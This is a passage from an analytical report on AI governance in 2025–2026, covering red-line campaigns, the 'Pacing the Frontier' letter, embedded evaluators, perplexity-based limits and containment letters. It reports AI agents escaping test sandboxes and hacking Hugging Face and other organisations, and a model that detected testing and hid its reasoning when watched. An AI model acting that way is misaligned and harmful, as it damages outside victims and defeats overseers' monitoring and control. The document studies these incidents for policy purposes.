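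On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief. The organisers had suggested that format, but for a different subject. The panel's 40 experts examined the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A red line could use that definition, but when the panel announced the brief, it presented findings and safety practices from other industries and did not propose prohibitions.

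This is probably what to expect from a body whose job is to inform governments. Ressa had launched the call with a warning about "engineered pandemics". At the panel's event a year later, she said the truth is "far more nuanced" than either doom or indifference, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio wanted a rational global discussion that included the uncertainty.

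Verifiable red lines are also hard to write. The article on the OECD's site compares bans on self-replication and "power-seeking". Self-replication involves identifiable actions that a tester can look for. Power-seeking is much harder to test for, because a system that requests more computing power may only be trying to finish a task its user set. The article recommends stating what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then working through the cases in between until few remain. Nobody has yet done this for a full list of red lines.

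The two forums did not endorse any red lines either. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, backed the declaration from the Indian summit, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments. The number of countries backing it rose to 89, plus the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

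The campaign for red lines went a little better in Geneva, where Secretary-General António Guterres named them as one of four priorities, with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN meetings. Global Partners Digital had announced in *Drawing the Line* (2026) that it would press for prohibitions on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. The UN's human rights office helped to run a session on putting red lines into practice, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the recurring themes in the official summary include unequal access to AI, human rights, children and international cooperation, but it does not list red lines among them.

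As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a resolution or ministerial statement opening treaty negotiations. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His timetable ends almost a year after the call's deadline, and he asked for risk management rather than a list of prohibitions.

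Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, longer than any of the other example red lines, but two days earlier they had agreed only to keep talking. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Since those talks had not produced a treaty on one red line, fifteen months was unlikely to be enough for a whole set.

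### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments should not lift the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked for a halt of at least six months. The new ban would have no time limit, and ending it would require persuading both scientists and the public. The institute argued in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could help solve pressing problems, but that companies were instead pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without broad public consent.

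More than 50,000 people had signed the new text by the time the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, described it in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. The count later reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

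The signatories don't specify who would determine that scientists agree, or how large a majority of the public would count as strong support. The institute published a poll in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. This suggests that the second condition, strong public support, was not met at the time. But the institute also organised the campaign, and many respondents had probably thought little about superintelligence before. A question that mentioned a cure for cancer or a Chinese lead in AI might have produced a different result.

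### Definition, verification and rivals

One objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on something undefined. The institute does describe superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is clear enough for discussion, but a court would have to decide what "significantly" and "essentially" mean. The description also applies to a finished system, whereas a ban on development has to stop work earlier, when a developer may not know what training will produce.

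Supporters can reply that a law could instead prohibit a step on the way to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called for immediate government actions, including a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. Capability limits, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, are another way to draw a line short of superintelligence. Either would be easier to enforce than the statement as written. But developers already use AI to write code, so a rule against self-improvement would have to specify how much automation to allow.

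Verification is difficult even with a good definition, because software is easy to copy and hide. The Red Lines organisers suggest that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could write standard auditing procedures and check compliance itself. They also point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors can weigh chemicals and watch them burn, but they would find it harder to confirm that no copies of a deleted AI model survive.

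The article on the OECD's site instead proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. An AI developer would have to show that its system would not cross a red line, just as the operator of a nuclear plant has to show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor. The article concedes that today's developers probably cannot do this, since users keep finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Taken literally, then, strict behavioural red lines could keep most current language models off the market, which some of the signatories who work for developers presumably did not intend. A burden of proof also doesn't help against a secret project, whose developer would never apply for permission. To find one, inspectors would have to monitor hardware, for instance through the reporting chips that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

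The political objection is that rivals would carry on. Dawn reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of ceding ground to China. The Red Lines organisers reply that even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and that rivals agreed treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Rivals can agree a treaty, but they have little reason to trust it without verification.

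The organisers also cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries negotiated without the largest military powers. This precedent is less useful for superintelligence because a similar treaty would leave out the United States and China, where the leading developers work. Other countries have some leverage as customers, and Aguirre wants them to close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. The United States and China have agreed that people should control nuclear weapons and, more recently, have agreed to a narrow arrangement for AI incidents, but neither agreement bans superintelligence.

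### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its allies announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 34 principles cover five themes: human control over AI, concentrated power, the human experience, personal liberty and the accountability of companies.

The unusual mixture of signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, as did Russell, Bengio and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told reporters that it was the first time such a broad coalition had endorsed "a very clear alternative" to the race to replace people.

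A coalition like this is hard to dismiss as one party's project or as the worry of a few computer scientists. Union newsletters, sermons and talk shows also carry its message to people who would never read a letter from AI researchers. Legislators learn something useful about voters when teachers and Bannon's audience want the same thing, but not much about whether the policy would work.

But the coalition's partners may not want the same thing. To a union, keeping humans in charge may mean protecting jobs, while a church may be thinking of human dignity and Russell of machines that resist being switched off. A bill that satisfied one partner might do nothing for the others, in which case their agreement would be little help in drafting it.

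Yet the declaration makes some specific requests, including a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, mandatory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Company leaders had voted on the Asilomar principles, whereas few of the declaration's prominent signatories would be burdened by its rules. That made it easier for them to agree on criminal liability for executives, but it gives companies no reason to comply voluntarily.

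Any effect of the declaration on American politics would be hard to isolate, because the institute had just started an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. If a candidate in one of those states adopted the declaration's demands, the advertisements would explain it at least as well as the list of signatories.

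### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

A year after Ressa's announcement, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell speech, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI. At the meeting, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

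In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

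A threshold of this kind is much weaker than a red line, since a developer that crossed it would trigger a meeting rather than a prohibition. The leaders set no thresholds, and their text is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the list. Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day it launched, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

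No government text from that week or the months after it is known to have adopted the Red Lines request or the ban on superintelligence. Given the summer's incidents, the reasons the leaders gave are enough to explain their later appeal without either letter. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the initiative responded to concerns from representatives of AI companies. The leaders also mentioned recent cases of AI systems breaking into real-world systems. The campaigns could still have helped to produce the appeal, since it came after them and Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as the Red Lines organisers had done. But the IAEA is the obvious comparison for anyone who wants international inspections.

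The appeal disappointed people who wanted stronger action. Aguirre called for licences, liability and criminal penalties, which every country could introduce without waiting for a treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch argues that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. Enforcement would be quicker than a treaty and could well deter another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But a hacking law applies once a system has broken in somewhere, and the signatories of both 2025 texts wanted governments to act before that.

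## Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing development across all the leading developers at once. The request was more modest than those of the 2025 campaigns, which asked governments to prohibit certain kinds of AI.

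### An option to slow down

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems begin to design their own successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. The signatories saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, in which case society might need to buy time for security measures and oversight.

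They added that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down, the problem Paul Berg had faced when he gave up his experiment alone. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how every week that an AI company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right, in its safety framework, to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

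The companies could try to agree among themselves, but competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, mentioned this obstacle, and by November lawyers were publishing advice on it, such as Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). A government can impose the same rule on every company, and it can negotiate with China.

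The signatories asked only for preparation for a possible slowdown, and many of them didn't want a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). This limited request let the organisers recruit both people who thought a slowdown was urgent and people who doubted it would ever be necessary. They also avoided the problem that made the 2023 pause letter fail, which was demanding a verifiable halt when nobody knew how to verify one.

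The disadvantage is that it is hard to tell whether the government has granted the request. A research grant for monitoring chips would count as support for an international effort, and a single meeting with Chinese officials might too.

### Who signed

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 by 2 August. A copy of the launch-day list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Readers had to rely on the organisers to verify that the anonymous signatories worked where they claimed to.

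The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders. Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter. The signatories also included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind.

Support varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures probably understate support among researchers, since the totals include people in jobs such as sales, but they show that Anthropic was heavily overrepresented.

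The signatories disagreed about what they wanted, as the pause letter's signatories had. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Micah Carroll of OpenAI went further, writing that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A legislator can safely infer that all of them wanted somebody to prepare, but not when they would want the preparations used.

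### Support, suspicion and a request that some found too weak

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Endorsing a request to someone else requires little of a company. Anthropic had also argued in June that the world lacked the tools for deliberate pacing, so the letter repeated its existing position.

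Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite view on the day his chief scientist's signature appeared. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports his complaint that talk from rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

Other critics were suspicious of the companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is partly right, because OpenAI and Anthropic both later delayed some work without waiting for anyone else. But those delays lasted weeks, and the signatories were worried that rivals would overtake any company that slowed down for longer. Critics also suspected the large laboratories of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The letter contained no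 rules, so this objection applies more to the laws that companies proposed afterwards.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signatories shared this worry and so asked for an international effort, but they didn't explain how to persuade China to join.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the letter for being too weak. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he objected that the signatories opened with AI's benefits when experts disagreed about whether it was somewhat or very likely to destroy civilisation. He also thought that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, so readers and signatories could understand it differently. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought a blunter text would have lost many of the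 signatures that made the letter important. He is probably right about the signatures, but the milder wording also allowed politicians to endorse the letter without accepting that the danger was extreme.

The Trump administration had argued that international governance of AI would handicap the United States against China, so the signatories were asking a reluctant government for help. But the government was already controlling individual releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials had some power to slow a company down, but they had few published rules, no shared criteria for when to use that power, and no way to apply it abroad.

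### The open-weights letter of 24 July

Four days before the pacing letter, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led the letter and that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

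The companies argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a few providers control all the advanced models, each is a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and fix them. The companies also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

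Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a response in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

The two letters are compatible in principle, since one concerns who may use and modify models and the other concerns how quickly developers build the most capable ones. OpenAI supported both. In practice, the letters conflict. A company that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, but distillation lets its competitors catch up cheaply. No government can recall a model's weights after their release if the model turns out to be dangerous.

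It would be very difficult to show that the open-weights letter influenced policy, because the companies wanted the government not to restrict open models, and it might not have done so even without the letter. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also have much more direct ways of reaching the administration than a public letter.

### Turning the request into tools

The pacing letter's clearest effect was on researchers who design policy. A week after it appeared, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered a list of proposals that had taken most of that week to draft. The paper defined pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. It suggested starting with American regulation and extending it abroad later. It argued that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable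 American models to distil from or steal.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divided the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good response. They found the evidence for rapid progress towards automation stronger than the evidence about how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, therefore proposed measures that would be useful even if the worst fears proved wrong, such as better information for the government and technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. If pacing became necessary, they wanted the government to set thresholds for dangerous automation. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to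 move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

Someone would still have to check that companies had moved those resources. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a method in November:

1. Each company logs every job it runs on its AI chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model and the purpose.
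2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one.
3. It sorts the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else, such as serving customers or monitoring for misuse.
4. It publishes the totals.

In one example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research, while one that is pacing uses 20%. The pacing company can use most of its chips to serve customers, so it loses less revenue than it would if it switched them off.

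Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method could not verify a real slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat, for instance by recording capabilities research as safety research. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then, but nobody has tested this on an uncooperative company.

This work passes the four tests better than anything governments did. Lifland and colleagues and the Institute for Progress both wrote after the letter, addressed its exact request, and named it as their reason for writing. Lifland's group had recently published an international pacing plan, so they did not get the idea from the letter, but it explains why they set other work aside that week to write about domestic rules. But the letter was addressed to the US government, and a think tank's proposal is useful only if an official adopts it.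 The Next Web reports that one congressman, Ted Lieu, connected the letter to a proposed "kill-switch" bill.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto summarises its three stages in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, laboratories in the United States and other democracies would coordinate. Third, some international coordination would eventually include China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

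"Pacing" was still an unsettled idea. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred the term "pacing" to "pause".

Amodei published a second part on 30 November, addressed largely to Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists what he wanted in a law:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
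- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access"
- a waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

The waiting period comes closest to what the July signatories had in mind, because it would directly limit how fast AI can speed up AI research. People would have time to study each model before it helped to build the next. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies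 are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the 60 days it wants Congress to require. This fits the letter's account of competitive pressure, but a company that didn't think 60 days were really necessary would do the same.

Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and pointed to a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulators honest, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies. Amodei's proposals partly address the objection about self-interest. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *On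 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he opposed two measures that a company mainly seeking protection would have asked for: a federal law overriding most state rules, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply.

Neither essay can easily be attributed to the letter. The first appeared six weeks after the letter and took its title from the letter's central phrase, which suggests influence. But Amodei had signed the letter, and his company had argued for pacing tools in June, so the influence may have run from Anthropic to the letter. Much of his legislative programme also predates the letter. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic framework that included independent evaluators, compulsory outside testing and the power to block a model. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which Amodei cited, also gave him a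 new reason to write. The letter's main contribution was probably to show him and Altman that staff at both companies would support a public call to slow down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise to admit evaluators is the easiest of these commitments to check. Before that promise, outside testers had mostly examined finished models. Embedded evaluators can watch training, read internal documents and talk to staff, so they may learn why a model misbehaved as well as how.

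Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would fund the work. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

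In mid-October Anthropic gave similar access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, including METR. The terms differ a great deal:

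| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | How the company builds and deploys models | Paid by Anthropic, and already its business partner |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
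| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that nobody had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, mostly ones approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects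 to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example, but OpenAI limited the first phase to one training run. Staffing also limited how much help METR could offer. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab.

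Anthropic came closer to keeping its word, but a report METR published in November shows how much a company can still withhold. METR's researchers had spent months studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This supports the July signatories' warning, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. For that study Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader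 right than it kept in the October agreement.

The July signatories had not asked for embedded evaluators, though a pacing agreement would need such inspectors. Amodei's essay is enough to explain OpenAI's promise, since Altman made it in direct response. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the November agreements as part of its commitments under an accord with the White House. California sued the company over its safety record the same week. The lawsuit can't explain the negotiations, which were already under way, but it gave OpenAI a reason to publicise their results.

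### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both reactions made an international effort look less likely.

Both governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. Of the steps governments took in the months after the letter, this most resembles what the letter requested, because it is international and the US government supports it. But an incident channel is for managing accidents, and neither government said the talks were meant to produce a way to slow AI down. Neither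 credited the letter, and the summer's break-ins gave them a strong reason to talk without it. If the dialogue becomes the forum where governments develop pacing tools, which is possible, the letter's influence should be reassessed.

Four days later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to maintain internal safety controls and submit to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

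The accord followed the letter, and the White House was the right addressee, but the accord is a poor match for what the letter proposed. Having auditors check a company's safety controls doesn't slow the company down, and the accord binds no foreign developer. It is much closer to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, published 17 days earlier, than to the letter. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry by then, which gave companies another reason to promise better behaviour. The letter may have helped make the subject respectable in Washington, though no official is known to have said so.

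### Limits based on perplexity

A pacing agreement also needs a way to measure a model's capability. On 22 November Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

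A language model reads text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If a model gives the two tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16, and their geometric average is the square root of that, 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so here it is 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

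OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the recent model, and the average probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That looks like a small gain for such a large difference in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the average probability would be about 50%.

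If developers agreed on a first limit of, say, 0.70, each could keep improving its models until it reached that limit, but would then have to show that it had met an agreed safety condition before continuing. OpenAI wants the first condition to concern monitorability, meaning people's ability to tell what a model is doing and why. Rodriguez says this has become urgent because OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

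Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. The most serious for a safety limit is that letting a model reason step by step before answering makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, and small improvements near it could mean large gains in ability.

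Companies' scores are also hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which its rivals can't use. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. A neutral organisation could solve part of the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and adjusting for token length. Google DeepMind researchers added that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

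Altman backed Pachocki's proposal, and on 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. No other developer is reported to have agreed, although Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people would struggle to keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable.

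The proposal came after the letter and fits part of its request well, since it is a technical tool for pacing the frontier. Pachocki was also among the most senior signatories, but his signature shows only that he already saw the need for such tools in July. OpenAI gave a different reason for its proposal. In September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to similar standards. That experience explains the proposal at least as well as the letter does, and it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to want everyone else under the same limit.

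### Guidelight's standards and grades

Companies won't trust a shared limit unless someone outside them writes the rule and checks who follows it. Guidelight, which helped organise the letter, has begun doing something similar without waiting for a government. It publishes standards for frontier developers, including one on keeping AI systems under control, and grades companies against them.

These standards are informal, and a company can ignore them, but developers can learn from them what an outside critic expects. The grades work much like those in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. They also suit the problem described in the letter, because a company that takes an expensive precaution can at least gain some reputation for it.

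Grades can't replace an agreement to slow down together. A good grade might make up for the expense of hiring more safety staff, but it would hardly make up for falling six months behind rivals. Guidelight's standards are more likely to be useful as a draft. A legislator or a group of companies that decided to set common rules could start from a text that someone had already tried to apply.

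## The autumn 2026 letters on containment and binding standards

During testing at several developers in 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Two open letters that autumn cited these break-ins as reasons for new rules. On 16 September, advocacy and research groups asked US Senate leaders for binding safety standards. On 13 October, more than 400 scientists asked developers to disconnect from the internet any models capable of cyberattacks.

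### Tests that affected outsiders

Developers test how well a model can attack computers by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox, an environment meant to confine its actions. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a sandbox in July attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to California's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

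Other developers then disclosed their own failures. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies and a Meta model hacked one. According to the Greek news site Infocom, Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the companies its models hacked learned of the break-in from Anthropic. Victims may not notice an intrusion, so outsiders often depend on the developer to look for it and disclose it.

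OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Such totals also can't show which developer is most careless, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more failures.

### A letter to Senate leaders

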